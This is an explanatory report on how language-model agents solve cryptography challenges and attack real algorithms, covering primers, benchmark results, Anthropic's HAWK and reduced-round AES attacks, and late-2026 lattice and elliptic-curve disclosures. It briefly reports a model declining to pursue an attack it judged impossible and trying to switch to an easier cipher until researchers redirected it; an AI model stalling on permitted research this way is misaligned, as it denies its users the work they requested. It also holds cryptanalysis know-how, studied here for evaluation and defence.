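# Language models in applied cryptography: solving challenge problems and finding misuse in code

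## The cryptography and the agents: what a reader needs to know

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping data secret, detecting changes to it and proving who sent it. Applied cryptography puts those methods to use in the software libraries, keys, settings and message exchanges that protect web traffic, payments and stored files. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve many cryptographic puzzles and find mistakes in real code when they can run commands on a computer. Understanding how they do this requires some school arithmetic and familiarity with a few basic algorithms. Cryptographers call such an algorithm a primitive, as distinct from the programs that use it.

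### Shared keys and fingerprints

In symmetric encryption, sender and receiver hold the same secret key. The usual algorithm is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES takes a block of 16 bytes, enough for the text "PAY EVE 100 EURO", and scrambles it by repeating a round of operations 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the key's length, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards to recover the original block. Without the key, no known attack on full AES is usefully faster than guessing it, and even the shortest AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

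Most messages are longer than 16 bytes, so a program also needs a block mode, a rule for applying AES to a series of blocks. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts every block separately. Equal blocks give equal ciphertext, so an encrypted payroll file with one salary per block shows which employees earn the same. Counter mode avoids this by encrypting a running counter together with a nonce and combining the resulting random-looking bits with the message. A nonce is a value that a program must use only once with a given key.

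Counter mode hides a message but does not protect it from changes. In the usual text encoding, the characters 1 and 9 differ in a single bit, so an attacker can turn a payment of 100 into one of 900 by flipping that bit in the ciphertext, without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption, commonly AES-GCM, detects such changes by adding a short tag that depends on the key and the whole ciphertext. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag that was sent.

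A hash function needs no key. SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same digest. A software publisher can post the digest of a file on its website. A user who computes the same digest from the downloaded copy knows the file arrived intact.

### Arithmetic with remainders

Public-key algorithms use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, hour 17 is shown as 5 because 17 mod 12 = 5. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reprints a small puzzle, *Dynastic*, whose cipher uses modular arithmetic. Its code numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter's position in the message (counting from 0) to its number, and reduces the result mod 26. A Z in position 3 becomes 25 + 3 = 28, and 28 mod 26 = 2, which is C. Subtracting the position mod 26 recovers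 the original letter.

Addition, subtraction and multiplication work as usual in modular arithmetic. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its modular inverse, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the original. For example, the inverse of 3 mod 7 is 5, because 3 · 5 = 15 and 15 mod 7 = 1. To divide 6 by 3 mod 7, we therefore compute 6 · 5 = 30, and 30 mod 7 = 2, which matches 6 ÷ 3 in ordinary arithmetic. A number has an inverse only if it shares no factor above 1 with the modulus. The number 2 has no inverse mod 26, because its multiples always leave even remainders, never 1.

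Euclid's algorithm finds inverses quickly, even for numbers of several hundred digits. To invert 7 mod 160, we divide repeatedly until the remainder is 1: 160 = 22 · 7 + 6, then 7 = 6 + 1. Working backwards gives 1 = 7 − 6 = 7 − (160 − 22 · 7) = 23 · 7 − 160. So 23 · 7 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 160, and the inverse of 7 is 23.

### Public keys and signatures

Symmetric encryption requires a shared key, but it doesn't provide a way for two strangers to establish one. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret shortcut, called a trapdoor.

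In RSA the trapdoor is a pair of prime numbers. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cryptography tasks for language models, includes an example small enough to do by hand. The primes are 11 and 17, and their product, 187, is the public modulus. The public exponent is 7. To encrypt the number 22, anyone can compute 22⁷ mod 187 = 44. The private exponent is the inverse of 7 modulo (11 − 1)(17 − 1) = 160, which is the 23 found above, and 44²³ mod 187 gives back 22. Anyone who can factor 187 can therefore find the private exponent. For a well-chosen modulus of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, no published method can find the primes on existing computers. Real programs also mix random padding into the message before encrypting it, because otherwise equal messages would give equal ciphertexts.

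A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key. A phone, for example, checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs an update. One common scheme, ECDSA, uses points on an elliptic curve, which a program can add together. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody has a practical way to compute d from Q.

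To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a fresh nonce k, takes a number r from the horizontal coordinate of kG, and computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·d) mod n,

where n is the number of different points that the multiples of G run through. The signature is the pair (r, s). Take n = 67, d = 5, h = 36 and k = 44, and suppose the curve gives r = 9. Then h + r·d = 81, which is 14 mod 67. The inverse of 44 is 32, because 44 · 32 = 1,408 = 21 · 67 + 1. So s = 14 · 32 = 448, which is 46 mod 67. A verifier who has only the public key computes s⁻¹ · (hG + rQ), which comes out as the point kG if the signature is genuine, and compares its coordinate with r.

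In ECDSA the nonce k must also be secret and uniformly random. Every other quantity in the signing equation except the private key d is public, so anyone who learns k can solve for d.

### Random numbers, certificates and TLS

Keys and nonces come from random number generators. Most of these start from a seed and calculate everything else from it, so their output is no harder to predict than the seed. A program that seeds its generator with the time of day in seconds has 86,400 possible seeds, and an attacker can try them all in moments. Cryptographic generators draw their seeds from unpredictable physical events in the hardware, and their past output does not help an attacker predict later output.

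A public key on its own does not show whose it is. A certificate ties the key to a name, such as a web address, and carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation whose own key browsers already hold.

TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https", combines these parts. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the browser checks a digital signature to make sure that the website is authentic, after which a symmetric cipher encrypts the traffic. Before encryption starts, the two sides need a fresh shared key, which they usually get from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. With modulus 11 and base 2, the browser might pick a secret 3 and send 2³ = 8, while the server picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. The browser computes 5³ mod 11 = 4 and the server computes 8⁴ mod 11 = 4, so they share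 the secret 4. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5 but, with numbers of realistic size, cannot work out the shared secret from them. The server also sends its certificate and signs a hash of the messages so far, which proves that nobody in the middle swapped the numbers. Both sides then derive their encryption keys from the shared secret.

### Six layers at which a system can fail

A system built from these parts can fail in several places, and the remedy depends on where it fails. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) let language models attack real cryptographic algorithms and sorted the successful attacks by whether the fault was in the design, its written specification, the code or a weakened parameter. Mistakes can also occur in the software that relies on an algorithm.

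| Layer | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | The algorithm itself has a mathematical weakness. | SIKE, a candidate for resisting quantum computers, fell to an attack that took an hour on a laptop, as Anthropic recounts. |
| Parameters | A badly chosen key, prime, exponent, nonce or size makes a sound algorithm easy to break. | A company uses a 512-bit RSA modulus, which rented computers can factor within hours. |
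| Implementation | The code contains an error, while the algorithm stays sound. | In code for the hash function Twister, Fluri and colleagues report a pointer error that skips blocks of the message. |
| Use of the library | A programmer calls a correct library in an insecure way. | An app's source code contains a fixed AES key, so every copy of the app shares it. |
| Configuration | Settings permit something weak that the software could refuse. | A web server still accepts TLS 1.0, which the internet's standards body retired in 2021. |
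| Protocol | Sound messages fit together in a way that an attacker can exploit. | A bank carries out the same signed payment order twice, because the order has no serial number. |

These categories are sometimes hard to separate. The specification of LIMA, another scheme intended to resist quantum computers, does not require programmers to reject a second way of writing the same ciphertext, so code that follows it correctly is still insecure. Fluri and colleagues count such a gap as a finding about the primitive.

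### How an agent works on a problem

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it repeatedly run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command to run. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The prompt grows with every round, and it has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Tokens are short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context,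 taking action and verifying results.

Wang and colleagues built a simple version of this loop for capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles in which the solver uses a planted weakness to find a hidden string, the flag. Their agent had at most 100 turns and could run commands, create files, submit its result for checking, or give up. It worked on a Linux machine with Python and SageMath, a mathematics system built on Python.

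One of their transcripts shows Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro facing a server that picks a secret number between 1 and n, prints the two primes whose product is n, and answers one question: the remainder when the secret is divided by a number the player chooses. The model listed the files, then read the server's source code. It hypothesized that asking for the remainder mod n would return the secret itself, since a number below n is its own remainder. It wrote a Python script to connect, ask, submit the answer and save the flag, and the script handled the one exception (if the secret equals n, the remainder is 0). It ran the script on the fourth turn, and the checking program confirmed the flag on the fifth. The model's explanation was a little off. Its notes listed the printed primes as part of the leak, but the attack didn't need them, because the server set no upper limit on the player's number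 and any number larger than n would have worked as well.

Often the first script fails, and the model uses its output to make the next guess. In another transcript, the same model concluded that a puzzle on a degenerate elliptic curve amounted to choosing numbers that add up to a given total. It tried lattice reduction, which finds short vectors in a regular grid of points, but this failed. It built a table of all 11,881,376 five-letter combinations for one half of the answer and found no match for the other half. Then it searched for simple relations among the puzzle's numbers, found none, and gave up at turn 41.

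### Why the agent leaves arithmetic to a program

Wang and colleagues also gave models the small RSA example as a multiple-choice question, without tools. Decrypting 44 means computing 44²³ mod 187. The quick way is to square repeatedly to get 44², 44⁴, 44⁸ and 44¹⁶, then multiply the powers whose exponents add up to 23. The first step is 44² = 1,936, which leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 187. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 65 and eventually chose "None of the above", although the right answer, 22, was on the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the same squaring wrong.

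An error of one is as bad here as an error of a hundred. If every later step is correct, the 65 leads to a plaintext of 66 instead of 22 (the reappearance of 66 is a coincidence). The slip is also hard to spot by eye. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when small models multiply incorrectly, their answers tend to be about the right size, with a mean error of 1.1% in one model.

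Part of the cause is how models write numbers. A model writes digits from left to right, but carries in a long sum run from right to left. Some models also read digits in groups of three, which makes it easy to misalign two long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) traced most of the addition errors of leading 2025 models to such misalignment and to missed or invented carries. The carry errors behaved as if they were independent, so if each risky carry fails with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

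By the same formula, even a small error rate per step makes a long cryptographic calculation likely to fail. Decrypting with a 2,048-bit RSA key by repeated squaring takes roughly 3,000 multiplications of 617-digit numbers. If each multiplication independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the whole calculation would succeed about one time in twenty.

Models have improved since GPT-4.1. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, found that the three strongest models tested in late 2026 multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without a mistake and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. RSA keys use numbers of that length, and the wrong answers looked just like the right ones.

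A program can do this arithmetic exactly. In Python, pow(44, 23, 187) returns 22 and pow(7, -1, 160) returns the inverse 23, and both commands are just as exact on numbers of 617 digits. Bie and colleagues still saw errors in a model that could run code, either because it did not use the tool or because it miscopied the result. Wang and colleagues reduced the copying by supplying, for many puzzles, a helper script that loads the long numbers directly, and by having the agent save the flag to a file.

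## Telling a flaw in the code from a flaw in the algorithm

When an agent's script recovers a key, someone still has to work out whether the flaw is in the code or in the cryptographic primitive. A programmer can fix a coding error with an update, but a weakness in the primitive affects every correct program that uses it, and replacing a primitive takes years.

### Four questions about a claimed break

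1. Does the attack work against a correct implementation? To find out, write the algorithm afresh from its specification, or take an independent library, and run the attack again. If it fails there, the flaw was in the first program. Sometimes, as with LIMA, the gap is in the specification. The post-quantum scheme DAGS uses one hash function for three purposes, and Fluri and colleagues point out that its specification never tells programmers to keep the three apart.

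2. Does it work at full parameters? Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds or shorter keys, and the results may not carry over. The best attacks on AES that Fluri and colleagues list take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven, while the real cipher has at least ten. If a live system chose the weak parameter itself, it has a parameter flaw.

3. Is the number of operations feasible? Memory and data count too, since an attack can need more ciphertext than anyone will ever send. An attack that beats guessing but that nobody can run is still a finding about the primitive, and cryptographers may replace the algorithm before the attack improves.

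4. Does it stay within the standard attack model, meaning the list of things an attacker may ask for? For public-key encryption, the usual model lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the target. One attack on AIMer, a South Korean post-quantum signature scheme, assumes that the same secret appears with many different public starting values. Fluri and colleagues class that as misuse.

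A claim that passes all four is a practical break of the primitive.

Answers to the third question differ by enormous factors. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all. But if a program signs two different messages with the same ECDSA nonce, an attacker can recover the private key in milliseconds with a few subtractions and modular divisions. The flaw is in how the program used the curve, and the curve itself is no weaker.

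### The case for attacking the code

That contrast supports a common argument, that careless implementations are the realistic target for anyone who turns a language model on deployed cryptography. It rests on four premises:

- Coding errors are common. Designers settle a primitive once, but every program that uses it is a new chance to make a mistake.
- They are cheap to exploit. An attacker who finds a skipped check may need only a laptop and a handful of queries.
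- They are well documented. Advisories and CTF solutions describe the same mistakes over and over, and models have read them in training.
- They are quick to verify, because a script either recovers the key or doesn't.

There is reason to prefer the code only if flaws in algorithms are rarer, harder to exploit, less documented and slower to check than flaws in code. The 2026 results support some of these comparisons better than others.

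### What CryptanalysisBench measured

CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, tests the comparison directly, because its targets are real algorithms with no planted weaknesses. (Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose models did well.) Most of its 191 tasks are candidates from four NIST competitions for block ciphers, hash functions, encryption for small devices and post-quantum algorithms.

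Tier 1 holds 49 schemes with known practical breaks. Tier 2 holds 142 schemes. The team found no published practical attack on 138 of them, and the attacks on the other four run too slowly for Tier 1. The team tests models on each Tier 2 scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions, which are meant to take between 2³⁰ and 2⁸⁰ operations to break. A separate challenge set contains reduced versions of widely studied ciphers such as AES, which have published attacks that nobody could run.

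For each task, the agent chooses a security game, which is a contest with a formal winning condition. The goal may be to recover a key, forge a message, find two inputs with the same digest, or identify which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the game allows. The agent has two hours to write an attack script, which the checker then runs against fresh secrets. If random guessing would win the game half the time, the script must win at least 17 out of 20 games, which would happen by luck about once in 800 tries.

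Each model had two attempts per task, and one success was enough.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken in any version (of 142) | Success rate on Tier 2 at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 24 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 37 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 29 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 31 | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 61 | 8.9% |

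Progress had been fast. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine Tier 1 schemes, and Haiku 4.5 broke none. In most failures, the model found the right weakness but didn't get as far as a working script. Given sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49, including SIKE after 8.9 hours. The scores also understate what the best models of the time could do, because safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests.

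Coding errors were more common than design flaws in Tier 2, but not in Tier 1. Of the 14 Tier 2 schemes that models broke at full strength, ten had bugs in the reference code, two had gaps in the specification (DAGS and LIMA), and two had a flaw in the design. In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's breaks exploited the design. But the team picked Tier 1 schemes for their known breaks, so those results are little guide to algorithms that have survived review, where a mistake is more likely to be in the code.

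The two design flaws in Tier 2 count against the premise about how much work an attack takes. SpoC, a candidate cipher for small devices, keeps an internal state that initially contains the key, and scrambles that state with a permutation that anyone can run backwards. The 128-bit version skips the initial scrambling if the message and the unencrypted data sent with it are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two encryptions, one of an empty message and one of a single block, reveal the whole state after one scrambling. Undoing that scrambling yields the key. The attack needs only two queries, and no coding error has an attack that takes much less work.

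KINDI is a key encapsulation mechanism, which uses the receiver's public key to deliver a fresh shared key. As a defence, the receiver in such schemes usually re-encrypts what it decrypted and rejects the ciphertext if the result doesn't match. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time and offered a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof is wrong, because slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key. An attacker can therefore send many variants, observe which ones the receiver accepts, and use the results to work out the private key. Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of either flaw.

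It is harder to tell how much the models relied on documentation. Every Tier 1 break is public, and a model may remember it. Fluri and colleagues read the transcripts of the successes and found no searches for the targets or their attacks, but a model can recall an attack without searching for it. On two tasks, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack but should analyze the code", so it may have recalled some attacks without showing this in the transcripts. Supplying the published attack did not help consistently. When given the paper on pqsigrm, the agent pursued a key recovery that required heavy computation and missed a far lighter forgery that it had found without the paper.

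AIMer served as a control, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agents had to recover a secret from outputs computed under public starting values. The published method works with 11 values in about 33 hours. Of the six models tested, two succeeded with an unlimited supply of values and two others with 150 and with 25, but none with 15 or 11. None rediscovered the published method. The successful models used simpler algebra. Their techniques included cancelling the secret between pairs of equations, which the published method does not do. The models could evidently attack a scheme without a known method to follow, though not yet as well as specialists.

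### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

Longer and more expensive runs achieved more. After using Claude Mythos Preview to find coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, Anthropic published two attacks by the same model on cryptographic algorithms themselves in July 2026. Each attack cost about $100,000 in model usage.

HAWK was a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard and had undergone two years of expert review. Its public key describes a lattice, an ordinary grid of whole-number points, in disguised coordinates, and the private key undoes the disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would speed up an attack, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos took about 60 hours to find one and to develop and check the attack. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea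 as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's estimates that the expected work to break HAWK falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for HAWK-256, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. At a billion steps a second, 2⁶⁴ steps would take nearly 600 years and 2³⁸ under five minutes. A real step is probably slower, but the work still falls by a factor of 67 million. Breaking HAWK-512 remains impractical, since 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take ten million years even at 10¹⁸ a second. Anthropic describes the result as halving the key strength, because users would have to double the key size to restore the old security. That would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which is its compactness.

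The second attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven. It saves time by storing intermediate results in a huge table and looking them up later. In one stage of the previous version, the attacker had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second.

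The people involved contributed mainly by keeping Mythos on the problem. It at first declined to look for an attack it judged impossible, and later tried to switch to an easier cipher. Over three days the researcher sent three substantive prompts, all telling it to keep looking for something new and worth publishing.

Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), called the two results "just very different in quality". They differ in how easily anyone can check them. The HAWK attack runs in full on the smallest size, so recovering a key shows that it works. Nobody can run the AES attack. Mythos took a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

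A flaw in an algorithm is as quick to confirm as a bug if the attack takes little enough computation to run. Mythos also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. Anthropic trusts this result more than the AES one because the attack can be run to completion within hours on a desktop computer.

### The lattice papers on ML-KEM and ML-DSA

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released papers on the mathematics behind two NIST standards already in use. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, as Diffie–Hellman does in older connections, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Ishikiriyama's *A Gentle Explanation of Anthropic’s Attack Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA* (2026), written for the software company wolfSSL, describes the main result as a quasi-polynomial attack that is not practical. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

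Quasi-polynomial describes how an attack's running time grows as the numbers get bigger. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes 2 to the power 100 · (log₂ n)². At n = 256, the first takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second takes 2⁶⁴⁰⁰, so the second is far slower. The second is faster only at sizes that nobody uses, such as n = 32,768, where the first takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the second takes 2²²⁵⁰⁰.

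The real formula behaves the same way. The lattices in these standards consist of k blocks of n coordinates each. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, put the attack's running time at n raised to the power poly(k) · log n, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why this does little harm at present. The attack's advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. Adding blocks makes the attack much slower, because its running time is exponential in a polynomial of k, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in a comment reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026). Even for the smallest versions of the two standards, the group estimates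 that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still infeasible.

So the result concerns the primitive, and better code would not remove it, but the attack is far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, and thinks a hurried change of keys or settings is the greater risk. Cryptographers have more reason for concern. The review group expects better versions of the attack soon and does not know whether they will reduce the resources needed at the sizes in use. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen. It found no faster way for ordinary computers to attack the main lattice systems, or for quantum computers to attack lattices without the block structure.

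### The weakness that the companies have not described

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", which rules out a coding error, and that they posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe the methods or give exact dates of discovery.

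They also said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers, which is consistent with what Anthropic had published days before. The undisclosed weaknesses do not affect ML-KEM and ML-DSA because those standards use different mathematics. The lattice papers do deal with the mathematics of the standards, but the size of the numbers protects the standards.

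The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

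On 7 December the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays that Anthropic knew of it by October and that OpenAI replicated it in November, which is not quite consistent with two separate discoveries. The flaw affects a weaker version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). Neither company has said which curves it means. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure, and that no company or agency has said the same of the curve that protects bitcoin. Outsiders therefore know that correct code does not protect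 against the flaw, but they do not know the key sizes involved, or how many operations and what access an attacker needs.

Whether a flaw is in the code or the algorithm still determines whether a maintainer can issue a fix or everyone has to move to something else, as Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to do with their own systems. But the forecast that models would find careless programming and leave deployed algorithms unbroken has failed. In July it could still be defended on the grounds that HAWK was only a candidate and the attack on AES fell three rounds short of the full cipher, but that defence has not held since 5 December. In a few hours of work on a well-reviewed scheme, a model is still more likely to find a bug in the code than a flaw in the mathematics.

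## Measuring models on capture-the-flag cryptography

Researchers usually use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to measure how good language models are at cryptography. The flag is a fixed string, so a program can check the answer. But a model's score also depends on which challenges the testers chose, what tools they supplied and how long they let the model work.

### How a test works

Wang and colleagues collected AICrypto's 150 capture-the-flag challenges from competitions such as Plaid CTF and DiceCTF. The challenges fall into five categories, and 137 date from 2023 or later. Earlier collections have far fewer cryptography challenges. Only 16 of Cybench's 40 security challenges involve cryptography, so one extra solve moves its cryptography score by about six percentage points. Three experts spent about 300 hours gathering and checking the AICrypto challenges. They also supplied a solution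 to each, so that testers can tell a hard challenge from a broken one.

In 73 of the challenges, the agent receives everything as files, typically the script that encrypted the flag and the script's output. In the other 77, it receives part of a server's source code and has to query the running server for the rest. The team replaced the competitions' challenge descriptions, which can contain clues, with standard prompts.

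The agent's software includes yafu, a factoring program. Each attempt is limited to 100 actions, and each command has a time limit. The time limit is five minutes if the reference solution runs in under a minute, and otherwise five times the reference solution's running time. Wang and colleagues added the time limit because models often tried to guess keys by brute force.

Each model makes three independent attempts at a challenge and is counted as solving it if at least one succeeds, a measure called pass@3. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five therefore has a 49% chance of solving it within three attempts and an 83% chance within eight. This is a sensible way to score an attacker, who can usually try again and can tell when a key is right, but pass@3 scores are not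 comparable with single-attempt scores.

Wang and colleagues drew the human baseline from competition scoreboards, using the success rates of the top ten entrants in each competition that published detailed rankings. These competitions covered 100 of the 150 challenges. The baseline is high because it excludes lower-ranked entrants. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the entrants did not work with the agent's tools and limits, and some may have had help from a model. At a San Francisco competition in 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by the security firm Include Security.

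Human scores can also change a lot between tests. Three doctoral students in cryptography answered AICrypto's 135 multiple-choice questions with a textbook beside them. In the first version of the study, from July 2025, they had eight hours and the best score was 78.5%. In the 2026 version, the limit was twelve hours and the best score was 94.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 97.8%, far above the first human score but only slightly above the second.

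### What the models of 2025 could solve

The top human entrants were well ahead of the models on the CTF challenges, solving 81.2% of their subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56.0% of the full set and o3, at its high reasoning setting, solved 54.0%. This three-puzzle difference could easily be chance. At its default setting, o3 solved 49.3%, o4-mini at high reasoning solved 46.0%, and the other 13 models all scored below 35%.

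The July 2025 version gives a finer breakdown, in eight categories. (Gemini had one solve fewer in that version.)

| Category | Challenges | Top-ten entrants | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical ciphers | 9 | 100% | 67% | 56% |
| Block ciphers, random numbers, hashes | 31 | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| RSA | 33 | 98% | 82% | 76% |
| Discrete logarithms | 10 | 71% | 40% | 60% |
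| Lattices | 24 | 66% | 29% | 21% |
| Elliptic curves | 13 | 57% | 38% | 31% |
| Homemade ciphers | 12 | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| Other | 18 | 89% | 44% | 50% |

In discrete-logarithm puzzles, the solver must find a secret exponent, such as one used in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. There were only ten of these puzzles, so Gemini's 40% and o3's 60% differ by two puzzles. The differences between RSA and lattice results are more reliable. The models did best on RSA, which has a long list of well-documented mistakes. Lattice puzzles need more mathematics, have less published material to learn from, and were also hard for people.

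Wang and colleagues read the failed attempts and found that models often applied a familiar attack without checking whether it suited the problem. One RSA challenge used ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and this created a relation between the ciphertexts. The models ignored the relation and kept trying standard ways of factoring the modulus. In another challenge, o4-mini used an attack that works only if the secret exponent has few ones in binary, without first checking that it did.

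Other failures came from misunderstanding the mathematics. In one discrete-logarithm puzzle, o3 confused arithmetic modulo a prime p with arithmetic modulo p − 1. Numbers in such a puzzle are reduced mod p, but their exponents are reduced mod p − 1. For example, the powers of 2 mod 11 repeat every ten steps, so 2¹³ leaves the same remainder as 2³, which is 8. Reducing the exponent mod 11 incorrectly gives 2², or 4.

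The 100-action limit rarely caused a failure. For most models, failed attempts ended after an average of 20 to 35 turns, often because the model gave up.

### A newer model with a smaller budget

A more recent AICrypto result looks worse at first sight. In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Do Agent Architectures Matter for Crypto CTFs?*, Voet (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on 74 of the challenges that need no server. The best score was 35.1%, well below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model.

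GPT-5.2 had one attempt per challenge, limited to 30 turns and 30 minutes, on a single processor core with 4 GB of memory. Wang and colleagues allowed three attempts and 100 turns, on a server with 64 cores and 528 GB, so one score can't be converted into the other. Three attempts would have raised GPT-5.2's score to 73% if it had a 35% chance on every challenge, but would have made no difference if it always solved the same 35% of them. The actual effect of extra attempts is probably somewhere in between.

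Voet's purpose was to compare five architectures, meaning ways of organising the agent's work, with the same model and tools.

| Architecture | How it works | Solved, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Reads the files, then writes and runs one solution | 22 |
| ReAct | Acts, reads the output and decides again, in a loop | 26 |
| ReWOO | Plans all its tool calls in advance | 23 |
| ADaPT | Splits the problem into parts if a direct attempt fails | 25 |
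| LATS | Drafts three plans, ranks them and switches if one fails | 23 |

The simple loop did best, but it solved only four more puzzles than the single pass, and with one run each the difference may be chance. Its advantage came mostly from fixing broken scripts. The single-pass agent often called SageMath functions that don't exist or passed the wrong type of value, and it could not retry. Voet found little sign that any architecture helped the model come up with new cryptographic ideas. Among the planning agents, ADaPT used 93% more tokens than the single pass on the puzzles it solved, and LATS ran out of time on 19% of all puzzles.

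A second Delft thesis, *Can Large Language Models reason?* (Taneva, 2026), tested Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on two graphics processors. Taneva chose a handful of AICrypto puzzles that people find easy, and the model solved none. One was an English text written in Greek letters, with each Greek letter standing for a Latin one. The model correctly identified it as a substitution cipher, then repeatedly tried to send it to Google Translate, although the text was not Greek and the machine had no internet connection. The model also often requested tools in the wrong format, so some of the failures had nothing to do with cryptography.

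### Training on generated puzzles

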